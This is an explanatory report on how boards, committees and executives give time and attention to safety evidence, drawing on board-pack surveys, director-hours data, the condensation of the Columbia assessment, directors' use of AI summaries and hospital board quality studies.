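# How much time and attention boards and executives give to safety evidence

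## Who approves, what reaches them, and how attention is measured

Boards of directors and senior executives regularly approve things that can injure or kill people, such as the restart of a chemical plant, a new surgical service or a crewed launch. They read papers written by others, listen to a presentation, ask questions and decide, seldom examining what they are approving for themselves. Safety evidence means the test results, incident records, analyses and arguments that bear on whether something is safe enough to approve. It often runs to more pages than a part-time director or a busy chief executive can read in the days before the meeting.

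The average board pack, the papers directors receive before a board or committee meeting, ran to 220 pages in 2025, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a guide published by the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland with the firm Board Intelligence. Pantelides estimates that reading such a pack takes between seven and 20 hours, and has heard that directors spend about four. Fewer than half of the organisations surveyed always send the papers five working days ahead. These figures need some caution because Board Intelligence promotes its own method of writing board papers and the four-hour figure is hearsay. If they are even roughly right, many directors vote on material they have not read in full.

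Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* quotes the rest of the thought, that people then have to allocate their attention among the sources that might consume it. Information overload usually means that more information arrives than a person can process in the time available, so their decisions get worse. A long board pack does not by itself show that a board is overloaded.

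### How boards, committees and executives divide the work

An approver is a person or committee whose consent an organisation needs before it goes ahead. Large organisations usually have several, who decide in sequence. Executives run the business and make proposals. The board sets limits on what executives may do and makes the largest decisions itself. Many board members are non-executive directors, who work part-time and do not manage the organisation. The company secretary brings information together for these directors, a role that the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* describes for British companies.

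Boards leave much of the detailed reading to committees, such as a risk committee, a group of directors who oversee the organisation's risks. Hospital boards more often put safety on the agenda as "quality", meaning how safe and effective patient care is. In Australia, 87 of the 100 largest listed companies had a committee with risk in its mandate in 2019, and 24 of those had one that dealt only with risk, according to the *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) by ASIC, the country's companies regulator. ASIC interviewed 60 directors and officers at seven large financial firms and collected more than 29,000 documents. The report covers misconduct, breaches of law and failed systems rather than physical injury, but the committees, packs and reports ASIC examined are much like those that handle safety elsewhere.

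ASIC wants directors to be informed enough to hold managers to account, without doing the managers' jobs. But directors get most of their information from the people whose proposals they are judging. One risk committee's charter stated that the committee relied on what management provided and that its members had no duty to look for breaches. ASIC accepted that the company did not behave that way, but still thought the clause could be read as permission to accept papers without question.

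Committees also create a gap in what reaches the full board. Some of the seven firms invited every non-executive director to the risk committee. These firms often seemed to give the full board a less detailed report afterwards, on the assumption that everyone had attended, when some had not.

### The chain of condensation

People shorten safety evidence several times before the board votes. Suppose engineers test the relief valves of a chemical plant before a restart. Their logs and readings are the source material, also called primary evidence. The engineers write a 370-page technical report, which leaves out most of the readings. The plant manager condenses this into a 30-page management paper, which also covers cost and schedule and ends with a recommendation. The executive committee may ask for cuts, and ICAEW's *Information overload*, an accountancy institute's advice to financial services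 boards, recommends using the committee's meetings as a filter. The paper opens with a one-page executive summary, the longest Pantelides would allow. At the board meeting, the manager speaks for a few minutes.

ASIC's figures cover the last steps in such a chain. The average length of a risk committee pack ranged from 137 to 703 pages, depending on the firm. The chief risk officer's "headline" report, meant to pick out or summarise the key risks, averaged between four and 42 pages. The full board learned of the committee's discussion partly from minutes, which often took some months to arrive, and partly from verbal updates, which often had very little time on the agenda.

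NASA shortened a safety assessment more sharply in January 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and a team of engineers assessed the damage while the crew were in orbit. The team cut its briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. The managers running the mission then spent three minutes on it in their own meeting. Columbia broke up on its return and the crew died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) said in its August 2003 report that information tends to get "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, and that weak signals can be lost.

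Someone still has to condense the material. ASIC objected only to unnecessary length, and it quoted the chair of one board whose directors had just received 900 pages for a round of meetings and who thought 130 would have covered the issues. The greater danger is in what the writer selects and where it appears. One chief risk officer's report dealt mainly with green-rated risks first and covered those over their limits later. Other reports had key information in appendices. ASIC also warned that a presenter who gives a verbal update without any analysis behind it will frame the seriousness of a risk through their own understanding or bias. A director who sees only the final version of a report cannot tell from it what earlier versions contained.

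### Four quantities that are easily confused

When people ask whether a board gave enough time to safety, they may mean any of four things.

The number of pages supplied is the easiest measure to establish, since anyone who has the pack can count them, but it is a poor guide to hours spent reading. Only the reader knows how long they spent, and often only roughly. MinterEllison's *When risk gets lost in the noise*, a law firm's note to directors, describes them reading what seems central, scanning what seems material and trusting that the author would have flagged anything alarming.

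Minutes of discussion are part of a board or committee's sitting hours, the time it spends in formal meetings. The risk committees in ASIC's review sat for about 10 to 37 hours a year and had to cover every kind of risk in that time.

An approval depends on whether the directors, when they vote, could explain what might go wrong, how strong the evidence is and what it leaves open. Documents can't show this, so researchers usually look for active oversight, meaning that directors question, change or reject management's proposals rather than just note them. This is a useful but imperfect sign of understanding, because a director may also ask a question after missing the answer in the board papers.

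Three invented boards show how far the quantities can diverge. Each has eight directors and must decide whether to restart a plant like the one above. At each plant, one relief valve has failed its test.

| | North | South | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages supplied | 400 | 30 | 30 |
| Reading time per director | 3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Discussion | 10 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Directors who know of the failed test | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

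North's directors received the management paper and the whole technical report, with the failure on page 312. They had three hours for 400 pages, or 27 seconds a page, and one director happened to stop at the right place. South's directors received only the paper, whose author had described the failure in the opening paragraph. East's paper was the same length, but its author left the test out, believing that a fitter had since repaired the valve. North's board had the most pages and hours but still knew far less than South's. South and East are identical on everything an outsider could count. East's directors read their paper and discussed it properly, but they approved the restart without knowing about the failure, and more time with the same 30 pages would not have revealed it.

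### What each kind of evidence measures

Surveys rely on self-reports. The chairs of ASIC's risk committees, for example, estimated that their board and committee roles took between five and 12 days a month. Such estimates may be too high. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) found that American and Belgian workers' estimates of their working hours were 5 to 10 per cent higher than the hours in their own time diaries. *Robinson research covered in the Irish Times*, a note from MPRC, a University of Maryland research centre, adds that people in high-status jobs, including chief executives, are more likely to overestimate their hours. However, *Is the workweek really overestimated?* (Frazis and Stewart, 2014) concluded that any such bias in the main American labour survey is small.

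Directors may be harder to survey than employees. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) reports that people overestimate their hours of paid work by 10 to 15 per cent and their hours of volunteer work by far more. A directorship is usually paid, but directors do much of the reading at home and at odd hours, so it resembles volunteering more than a week at the office. This inference from other kinds of work suggests treating directors' estimates of their reading time as upper limits. Some surveys collect opinions about reading instead of measuring it. In Pantelides's survey, 63 per cent of respondents said they were not confident that directors had fully read the pack, and many of them were judging somebody else's reading.

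Records such as packs, agendas and minutes avoid errors of memory but contain only what somebody chose to write down, so minutes tend to make boards look more passive than they are. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government had a large stake. Management presented a single option on 99 per cent of the issues, and the boards asked for more information or an update on 8 per cent. The first figure is probably sound, since a secretary would likely record a formal choice between options. The second may be too low, because brief minutes can leave out a question that a manager answered on the spot. ASIC found that the minutes it reviewed were often "brief and formulaic", and it generally could not judge from them how well directors had exercised oversight. Six of its seven firms held closed risk committee sessions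 without most or all managers, and two of those six kept no minutes of them.

Time diaries measure hours better. Bandiera, Guiso and colleagues (2011), in *What Do CEOs Do?*, recorded how 94 heads of large Italian firms spent a week fixed in advance, reasoning that a chief executive's time is scarce and that its use reveals the firm's priorities. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, extended the method to 1,114 chief executives in six countries, recording every activity in one working week. A diary can show that an executive spent two hours on a safety report, and with whom, but not what the executive took in. A single week may also miss the days before a big approval, when reading habits matter most.

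Experiments are the only method that measures understanding directly, because the experimenter controls how much information each participant gets, knows the right answer and can count the mistakes. But the task is artificial. Participants work briefly on an invented problem, no colleague has briefed them, and nobody gets hurt if they choose badly. An experiment can show that extra pages impair judgement under those conditions, but not how large the effect would be for an experienced director who has a week's notice and can phone someone with questions.

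Inquiries give the most detailed accounts of single decisions. CAIB had the e-mails, slides and meeting tapes, which other researchers who study boards or executives hardly ever get. But governments convene inquiries after disasters, so the sample consists of failures. For example, NASA's managers cleared the shuttle flight before Columbia's by restating earlier assessments of foam loss, although foam had hit a booster on a recent launch. That flight succeeded, and no inquiry would have examined the review if Columbia had not been lost. Nobody knows how many badly condensed briefings led to decisions that turned out well, so inquiries can show how unread or buried evidence contributes to an accident but not how often it does. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive warning look clearer than it was. CAIB was aware of this and invited David Woods, a specialist at Ohio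 State University, to speak to it about hindsight bias.

Some of these errors make attention look higher than it was and others make it look lower, which helps in interpreting the measures. If directors overstate their reading time, and the time they report is still too short for the pack, the real shortfall is larger. If minutes understate how often boards intervene, a board that looks active in its minutes was probably active in the meeting.

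### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also need someone's consent before they train, deploy or release a system, and those approvers face the same chain of summaries. The chain starts with test data and transcripts of what the system did. The system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards, already condenses these. This is the reason for the demand that approvers read source material as well as summaries. Whether they can do so depends on their reading capacity, the number of pages a person can read and understand in the time before a decision. AI tools may ease the shortage of reading time or add another layer of summary. Pantelides lists drafting executive summaries and summarising papers for directors among their uses, so an approver might one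 day read an AI-written summary of a model's test results. Pantelides also advises directors not to rely on such a summary alone, and those who follow that advice still need time to read the underlying material.

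## What directors report about their hours and board papers

In surveys, directors of American public companies report spending about 240 to 320 hours a year on each board they sit on. That is six to eight working weeks, and it includes meetings, committee work and travel as well as reading. The surveys cover board work as a whole, so they don't show how many hours go to safety evidence. They do give a rough upper limit on a director's time and some idea of how much paper directors have to read in it.

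### Hours per directorship

The lower figure comes from the *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) by Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors and executives. Among the 751 American directors who responded, those on public company boards reported spending an average of 242 hours a year on board work, and those on private company boards reported 148. In the firm's previous survey, which its *Specialized Directors* (2024) dates to March 2023, the averages were 321 and 150.

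The reported fall of a quarter in public company directors' hours over sixteen months is more likely to come from the sample than from a real cut, especially as 70 per cent of all the 2024 respondents said their hours had gone up. In 2023, 743 directors took part but only 95 answered the follow-up about hours, and the averages imply that about 70 of them sat on public company boards. Directors with unusually demanding boards may have been more willing to answer the follow-up, and all 95 were describing their "most complex board". The definition of board work may have changed too, but the 2024 version explicitly counts conversations with managers and other directors outside meetings, which would raise reported hours. Spencer Stuart itself calls comparisons between the two years "problematic", and the 2024 figure deserves more weight.

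The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, gives a figure nearer the top of the range. In *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, Sikora (2025) reports that the time independent directors spend on the role rose over a decade from less than 250 hours a year to more than 300. Sikora, who runs surveys for NACD, doubts that it can rise much further before people start to question whether these directors are still independent. The average board in the Russell 3000, an index of American listed companies, has had about ten members since at least 2017, so boards have not spread the work over more people.

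Most respondents to Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment*, an undated survey by another recruitment firm, estimated that a director's role takes 20 to 40 days a year and a chair's takes 40 to 60. The firm gives both estimates a margin of "plus/minus 20 days", so the low end for a director is zero.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises banks in the euro area, collects declarations of how much time candidates will spend on the role when it assesses whether they are fit to join a bank's board. In applications from 2018, ECB (2019) found that ordinary non-executive directors declared an average of 22 days a year and chairs 42. ECB (2026) found that the average had risen significantly in data from 2022 to early 2025. The ECB warns that the declarations may not match the time directors actually spend. Candidates also have a reason not to declare too little, because they want the ECB's approval.

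| Survey | Who reported | Time per year | In hours, at eight a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer Stuart, 2023 | US public company directors, about 70 | 321 hours | 321 |
| Spencer Stuart, 2024 | US public company directors, about 460 | 242 hours | 242 |
| Sikora, 2025 | Independent directors | Over 300 hours | Over 300 |
| Egon Zehnder, undated | Most respondents, for an ordinary director | 20 to 40 days | 160 to 320 |
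| ECB, 2019 | Non-executive directors of euro-area banks | 22 days | 176 |

These averages agree well enough to show that a directorship takes more than a few days a year on average and well under half of a full-time job, but they are too rough for finer comparisons. Spencer Stuart's two surveys differ by 79 hours, which is probably more than the whole rise Sikora reports over ten years, so a change of that size can come from differences in who answered and what they were asked. Individual directors vary far more than the averages do. Their declarations to the ECB ranged from 2 to 116 days a year, with an average of 22.

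### Pages and reading time

Much of the survey evidence on board pack length comes from Board Intelligence, which sells software for writing board papers and so benefits when boards are unhappy with their current papers.

The research's main finding is that the average board pack is 220 pages long. Gearing-Bell, a manager at the corporate services firm Law Debenture, wrote an account of the research after hearing it presented at the Chartered Governance Institute's annual conference. The data came from 1,857 people at 1,676 organisations. Since 2019, the average pack had grown by 27 per cent and the number of board meetings a year by 34 per cent. If both averages hold for the same boards, directors now receive about 70 per cent more pages a year than in 2019.

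Board Intelligence says the 220-page figure comes from its own self-assessment research with the institute, so Gearing-Bell's account reports the same study and does not independently confirm it. The data come from people who chose to fill in online tools for scoring a board pack or calculating its cost, and organisations that are happy with their packs have less reason to do that. Pack lengths also vary widely. In results up to 2023, Board Intelligence put the average at 226 pages, but 40 per cent of packs had fewer than 100.

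Larger companies produce longer packs. *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (Pantelides) gives an average of 294 pages for businesses with a turnover above £500 million, up from 267 in 2023. Committee packs bring the total to nearly 600 pages a month. In the United States, a report by Board Intelligence and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and in-house lawyers, puts the load at 300 to more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings (summarised in Governance Intelligence, *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back*, 2026). Board Intelligence, a vendor, helped produce all of these figures, but they are not implausible, since the risk committee's packs alone averaged more than 700 pages at one of the firms ASIC examined.

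The evidence on reading time is weaker. Pantelides writes that directors spend three to four hours on each board pack, citing the company's advisory work. Van Gaver's *In the boardroom, size matters* reports an older survey by Board Intelligence and Cambridge Judge Business School, which found an average of just under four hours, 30 per cent more than in 2011. Of the survey's 50 respondents, 36 were company secretaries and five were non-executive directors, so most of the answers were guesses about how long other people spend reading at home.

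Board Intelligence then converts hours into pages at a rate of 30 pages an hour. At that rate, a director with four hours reads 120 pages, and van Gaver concludes that almost half of the average pack goes unread. Van Gaver attributes the rate to "our advisory work". Neither article cites a published study for it or describes a test in which directors read real papers and then answered questions about them.

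Both authors also present 30 pages an hour as an upper limit, and Van Gaver applies it to a reader who already knows the subject. The company's own guide allows seven to 20 hours for an average pack, or 11 to 31 pages an hour, so 30 is at the fast end. At 11 pages an hour, someone who reads for four hours would finish 44 pages, a fifth of the average pack.

Pages are a poor unit for measuring reading speed, because one page may hold a single chart and the next a dense table of test results. This variation also makes it hard to apply laboratory reading speeds, measured in words per minute, to a board pack. Thirty pages an hour may be reasonable for a monthly finance report that a director has seen many times, but it is probably too fast for an unfamiliar technical assessment. Until someone times directors reading such assessments, thirty pages an hour is best treated as the most that a well-prepared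 reader could manage.

A director who spends three to four hours on a 294-page pack has between 37 and 49 seconds for each page. Some pages need less than that, but a page that explains why a safety test failed probably needs much more. This supports the argument that packs are too long to read properly, without relying on a reading rate.

Reading the main board pack takes up a small part of the hours directors report. Pantelides reports that the average board meets eight times a year. At three to four hours a pack, reading for those meetings takes 24 to 32 hours a year, or roughly a tenth to an eighth of the 242 hours that American public company directors reported. The meetings themselves take about 30 hours, if each lasts the 3 hours and 48 minutes that Pantelides gives for businesses with a turnover above £100 million. These estimates are rough because they combine data from different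 countries. Much of the remaining time goes to committees. In Spencer Stuart's 2023 survey, 43 per cent of public company directors who answered about audit committee work spent six hours or more a month on it, including reading. A rise in total hours therefore does not show that directors are reading the main pack more closely.

Most of the extra pages cover subjects that matter for safety. Of the board packs that had grown in van Gaver's survey, 92 per cent contained more reporting on compliance and regulation and 88 per cent contained more on risk. Boards had asked for this material or been obliged to accept it, but the length and frequency of meetings had hardly changed, so directors had to read it in their evenings and weekends.

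### What directors think of their papers

According to Pantelides, only 36 per cent of directors surveyed by Board Intelligence in 2024 thought that their board packs added value, and 57 per cent agreed that finding the key messages was like looking for a needle in a haystack.

It is much harder to say whether packs are getting worse. Pantelides compares the 36 per cent with 48 per cent the year before and concludes that quality is declining. But in Board Intelligence's yearly results, the share who said their papers helped discussion fell from 52 per cent in 2020 to 28 per cent in 2022, then rose to 48 per cent in 2023. Board papers do not change that much in a year, so a different mix of respondents each time would explain the swings more easily. The 2023 figure also covers governance professionals as well as directors.

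Acting carelessly on some of the complaints would make safety reporting worse. In the 2020 to 2023 data, 62 per cent of board members and governance professionals found the information they received too operational and not strategic enough. By 2024, 80 per cent of directors thought their board was "stuck in the weeds". Records of failed valve tests and near misses are operational detail, and if a company secretary cuts them, directors may learn less from the board pack even though they prefer it.

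Governance Intelligence reports that directors at half of the organisations in the 2026 American study had said in the previous two years that their board materials were too long, and at 43 per cent that they were too detailed. Governance teams have responded by encouraging executive summaries, cutting appendices and moving reference documents to the online portal where directors collect their papers. These changes are sensible for most agenda items, but appendices and reference documents are also where a board is most likely to find source material. A director can still open the full test report on the portal, but is unlikely to do so unless the shorter paper gives them a reason.

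In Pantelides's figures, 42 per cent thought that management were not upfront enough about bad news, a complaint that bears more directly on approvals. The Society for Corporate Governance's *C-Suite Weighs In on Board Effectiveness* (2026) draws on a survey that asked executives what management could do to make the board more effective. The most popular choice, at 32 per cent, was greater transparency about key risks or internal challenges, and only 11 per cent chose better board materials. So the executives who responded saw little wrong with the papers as documents, but many thought that management should disclose more. Shortening the pack would not help a board like the invented East, whose paper left out the failed test.

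PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* advises executives to bring out risk and uncertainty in board packets, and to acknowledge failures as well as successes. OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, a Spanish press report, covers PwC's 2026 survey of 599 American directors. Only 46 per cent rated the information they received on their company's AI strategy as good or excellent. When asked about measures that connect the results and risks of AI to business performance, 82 per cent rated them fair or poor or did not receive any. These questions concern commercial performance more than physical harm, but a board that lacks good information about AI's commercial performance may well lack it about physical harm too.

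Late delivery makes board papers harder to review. A fifth of the directors in Pantelides's data rarely or never received the pack on time, and 35 per cent of American directors in another Board Intelligence study were frustrated at getting papers too late to review them adequately. In *Our annual Boardroom Bellwether report* (Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, 2026), 58 per cent of the more than 300 governance professionals surveyed saw the quality of board information as a key influence on scrutiny and diligence.

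Directors worry less about the time they have in meetings. In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74 per cent of directors said they had enough time in board meetings to cover the relevant topics. Pantelides calculates that an average agenda of 11 items leaves at most 21 minutes for each, and presents this as a serious problem. The two findings are compatible, since most items may need only a few minutes. The directors' satisfaction is also weak evidence about safety, because directors who have missed a problem in the papers will not feel they needed longer to discuss it.

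### Using AI to get through the pack

A director with one evening to read 300 pages of board papers can now ask an AI tool to summarise them. Estimates of how many directors do this depend heavily on who is surveyed.

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance from 92 public and 14 private companies in March and April 2026. Of the 73 people who responded to one question for public companies, 71 per cent did not know whether the board or its committees had used AI in the past six months for meeting-related work, such as summarising papers or preparing questions for management.

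Those respondents were mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who send out the papers but do not see what a director does with them at home. The 71 per cent therefore measures how little they know about directors' habits, and is almost no evidence of how common AI use is. They are better placed to describe company rules. Only 8 per cent of 72 public-company respondents, or about six companies, reported any expectation that a person would review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy. Fifty-one per cent had no AI policy or guidance written for the board.

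A survey of directors gives a very different picture of AI use. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports answers from 104 directors of American public companies in 2026. In the previous six months, 82 per cent had used generative AI in their board work, up from 66 per cent in September 2025. About 30 per cent had used it to summarise board books or other meeting materials. Both directors and secretaries could say whether their company had guidance on directors' use of AI, and similar shares said it had none, at 54 per cent of directors and 51 per cent of secretaries. The sample is small, and the magazine ran the survey with the research arm of Diligent, which sells board software.

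The directors' answers about confidentiality are harder to trust. Nearly half had heard of board members using public AI tools for board work, but 96 per cent knew of no case of anyone putting board materials into an unapproved tool. Perhaps those board members used public tools only for background research. Directors may also be reluctant to report a breach, in which case more than the 30 per cent who admit to summarising their papers could be doing so.

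Norwegian data suggest a similar level. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) analysed 777 responses from board members for *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a study that the Norwegian School of Economics ran with Orgbrain, another seller of board software. Of the 513 who answered a question about what they used AI for, 40 per cent used it for pre-reading and summarising board materials. That is about 28 per cent of those who said whether they used AI at all. Members chose whether to take part, and 57 per cent of them used AI every day, so Lang and colleagues treat their adoption figures as an upper bound. The respondents sat on many kinds of board, including those of housing cooperatives and charities.

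Surveys that ask about AI use more broadly get more varied answers. OnBoard (2026), another software vendor, found that 92 per cent of directors used AI for board work. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* found that 40 per cent used it in their oversight role, up from 35 per cent a year earlier. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since a director who has asked a chatbot to explain an accounting term has used AI for board work but might not call that oversight. The vendors' respondents may also be keener on software than most directors. Answers to the narrower question about summarising papers are more consistent, and suggest that somewhat under a third of directors in these samples have done it at least once.

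Nearly four in five of the Norwegian users of AI said it saved them time in preparation, but only a quarter reported several benefits for risk management and quality. Of all the respondents whom Lang and colleagues asked about their concerns, 69 per cent named the accuracy and reliability of the output. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 35 per cent of directors listed overreliance on AI outputs, and the weaker human judgement that follows, among their top concerns about AI.

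These percentages don't measure what directors do after reading the summary. One director may use it to find the ten pages that need careful study, and so make much better use of the same four hours, while another may read only the summary. Both would give the same answer in a survey, although only the first would have looked at the evidence.

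## Hospital boards: time given to quality and its link to patient outcomes

Researchers have studied safety oversight more closely on hospital boards than on any other kind. Quality is a regular item on most of these boards' agendas, so a chair can estimate how much of a meeting it takes up. Hospitals count deaths and infections and record whether patients received the recommended treatment, and in the United States the government publishes many of these figures. Researchers can therefore compare what a board does with what happens to the hospital's patients. This is harder for chemical plants, where serious accidents are so rare that a careless board may go years without one.

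Parand, Dopson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, screened more than 15,000 titles and abstracts from 1983 to November 2010 and found only 19 studies that fitted their question. Fourteen were American, and nine focused on boards. All but one looked at hospitals at a single point in time. Most relied on what managers said about their own work or their colleagues', and only five also used an objective measure of care, such as death rates.

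### How much time boards report

The best-known figures come from *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010), a survey answered by 722 chairs of American hospital boards. *Governing for Quality in a 'No-Outcome, No-Income' World* (2010), an article for hospital board members in Trustee, gives 922 chairs, which is probably the number approached. Quality was on the agenda of every board meeting at 63 per cent of the hospitals, and finance was at 93 per cent. Only 42 per cent of the boards spent at least a fifth of their time on clinical quality.

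Chief executives gave similar answers in *Board engagement in quality* (Jiang, Lockee and colleagues, 2008), one of the studies that Parand and colleagues summarise. Three-quarters said that most or all board meetings had a specific item on quality, but only 41 per cent said the board spent more than 20 per cent of its meeting time on quality.

Parand and colleagues also cover two surveys that used a quarter of board time as a threshold. Vaughn, Koepke and colleagues (2006) surveyed senior executives at 413 American hospitals for *Engagement of leadership in quality improvement initiatives*. Baker, Denis and colleagues (2010) surveyed board chairs for *Effective governance for quality and patient safety in Canadian Healthcare organizations*.

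Health systems run several hospitals under one board. *Board oversight of patient care quality in community health systems* (Prybil, Peterson and colleagues, 2010) found that these boards spent an average of 23 per cent of their meeting time on quality and safety, 25 per cent on finance and 27 per cent on strategic planning. The data come from a questionnaire sent out in February 2007, which the chief executives of 123 of the 201 systems returned, according to the research team's fuller report, *Governance in High-Performing Community Health Systems* (Prybil, Levey and colleagues, 2009).

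| Survey | Who answered | Board time spent on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Vaughn and colleagues, 2006 | Executives at 413 US hospitals | A quarter or less at 72% of hospitals, more than half at about 5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2008 | 562 US chief executives and presidents | More than 20% on 41% of boards |
| Jha and Epstein, 2010 | 722 US board chairs | At least 20% on 42% of boards |
| Baker and colleagues, 2010 | Chairs of 79 Canadian organisations | At least 25% on a third of boards |
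| Prybil and colleagues, 2010 | Chief executives of 123 US health systems | 23% on average |

Across these surveys, a typical board spent roughly a fifth of its meeting time on quality. The health system boards spent only slightly more time on finance, so quality was hardly neglected.

The estimates are too rough to support much finer distinctions. At the 30 hospitals in Joshi and Hines's *Getting the board on board* (2006), also in the review, chief executives put the share at 35 per cent and chairs put it at 27 per cent. (Parand and colleagues describe this share in one place as time spent discussing quality and in another as meetings with quality on the agenda, but the two groups disagree on either reading.) If people who attend the same meetings differ by eight percentage points, a survey can't reliably distinguish boards that spend 20 per cent of their time on quality from boards that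 spend 25 per cent.

"Quality" also covers more than safety. Under the usual American definition, quality care is safe, timely, effective, efficient, equitable and centred on the patient. A board can count a discussion of waiting times or patient satisfaction as time spent on quality, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of time boards gave to safety.

### A fifth of a meeting in minutes

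The time boards spend on quality seems shorter in minutes than as a percentage. Becker's Hospital Review's *30 Survey Findings on Nonprofit Health System Boards* cites a 2013 survey by the Governance Institute, a membership organisation for non-profit hospital boards, in which 52 per cent of 60 health system boards scheduled between two and four hours for a meeting. Prybil's 23 per cent would take up 28 minutes of a two-hour meeting, 41 minutes of a three-hour meeting and 55 minutes of a four-hour meeting.

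Boards probably spend much of that time listening to presentations. In The Governance Institute's *Think Bold* (2023), a later edition of the same survey, boards spent an average of 57 per cent of their meetings listening to reports from managers and committees. If the quality item follows the same pattern, at most 18 of the 41 minutes remain for questions and discussion. This estimate is rough because the surveys are sixteen years apart and boards may discuss quality more than other subjects.

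Some of the boards in the 2013 survey met quarterly, and the largest group met ten or eleven times a year. At 41 minutes a meeting, a full board spends roughly three to seven and a half hours a year on quality. In that time, it has to cover infections, medication errors, patient complaints and all other quality issues across several hospitals.

The percentage of meeting time spent on quality can also rise because the meeting is shorter, even if the board gives quality no more attention. Thirty minutes is 17 per cent of a three-hour meeting and 25 per cent of a two-hour one.

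### How researchers linked board time to patient care

Jha and Epstein compared the chairs' answers with public data on 19 recommended practices in the treatment of three conditions, to see whether boards at the best-performing hospitals behaved differently from boards at the worst. In Parand and colleagues' summary, high performers were more likely to spend at least 20 per cent of board time on quality, to discuss it at every meeting and to have a quality committee. They were also more likely to review a dashboard (a short set of indicators) regularly. Trustee reports that 91 per cent of high performers did this, against 62 per cent of low performers. All four differences were statistically significant. However, the public data recorded whether staff gave the recommended treatment, not whether patients recovered.

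In *Board oversight of quality* (2009), Jiang and colleagues compared survey answers from chief executives at 490 hospitals with treatment data and death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Hospitals whose boards had a specific quality item in their meetings averaged 83.2 per cent on recommended treatment and 6.5 on the mortality score, for which lower is better. The other hospitals averaged 78.5 per cent and 8.6. Hospitals with a board quality committee scored 6.2 on mortality, against 7.9 for those without one.

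Some practices made no clear difference. Hospitals that trained their board members in quality had almost the same results as hospitals that did not. The same was true of hospitals that told the board what managers had done to correct the causes of adverse events, although this is the practice closest to showing directors safety evidence. Such reports may do little good, or hospitals with more adverse events may write more of them.

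Vaughn and colleagues directly compared board time with an index of deaths, illness and complications. Hospitals did better on the index if the board spent more than a quarter of its time on quality, received a formal report on quality performance, or tied executives' pay partly to quality. Parand and colleagues' table lists figures of 83 for board time, 302 for the formal report and 239 for pay. The table has no explanation of the scale, but if the three figures are comparable, time had the weakest link with outcomes.

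The evidence on the time boards spend on quality is therefore narrow. Jha and Epstein linked this time to recommended treatment, and Vaughn and colleagues linked it to outcomes. The mortality differences that Jiang and colleagues found concern agenda items and committees.

### What else could explain the link

Epstein described the finding to O'Reilly (2009), a reporter for a medical newspaper, as "a close association" between boards' attention and the quality of care. That wording is accurate, but an association can have several explanations.

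Chairs may misreport how their boards spend time. They could not have inflated the treatment data, which came from elsewhere, but the chairs of Jha and Epstein's low-performing hospitals were poor judges of how their hospitals performed. Trustee reports that 58 per cent of them thought their hospital did better or much better than the typical American one. If they also overstated their boards' attention, the real gap in attention between good and bad hospitals is wider than the survey shows, but it is narrower if the chairs of well-run hospitals were more aware of what they were supposed to say.

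The quality of care may also affect how much time boards spend discussing it. Managers with good results are probably happy to present them at length, but a board that has just been through a scandal may talk about little else, which would make long discussions look harmful. These effects work in opposite directions, and a one-time survey cannot show which is stronger. Researchers would need to follow the same hospitals for years and see whether care improved after boards changed how they spent their time. Parand and colleagues call for studies with more than one time point.

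Good management is the most plausible alternative explanation for the link between board time and patient outcomes. A capable chief executive improves care on the wards and also brings the board clear data worth discussing. Boards would then spend more time on quality in hospitals with better care, even if their discussions had no effect. Only one of the quantitative studies in the review reported properly controlling for such differences between hospitals.

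*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) examined boards, front-line managers and quality of care together in the United States and England. Better-managed hospitals provided better care, and hospitals with higher-rated boards had better management. Relias Media, a healthcare publisher, reports that hospitals with above-median boards scored 2.98 for management, compared with 2.70 for the rest. It also reports that a rise of one standard deviation in the board score went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in the management score, which is a modest relationship.

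This has two possible explanations, which cannot be distinguished using Tsai and colleagues' surveys. An attentive board may help patients by pushing managers to improve, in which case controlling for management would wrongly remove the board's effect. Or good managers may produce both an attentive board and good care.

Time spent on quality may also reflect a board's commitment but have little effect by itself. A board that cares about safety will tend to discuss it longer, but it will also set targets, recruit members who understand medicine and follow up on bad results. If a regulator ordered every board to spend a fifth of its time on quality, indifferent boards could comply just by listening to longer presentations.

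A comparison with England gives some support to this view. Jha and Epstein (2013) surveyed the chairs of English hospital boards, and 132 of 171 replied. English boards spent a larger share of their time on quality than American ones, and according to Becker's Hospital Review, nearly a third of the chairs said their members had substantial experience in quality, compared with 19 per cent in the United States. Yet the link between a board's engagement and its hospital's performance was generally weaker in England. If extra time reliably improved care, one would expect to see that link in England too. However, the English sample was much smaller, and time may matter less once most boards spend a reasonable amount of it on quality.

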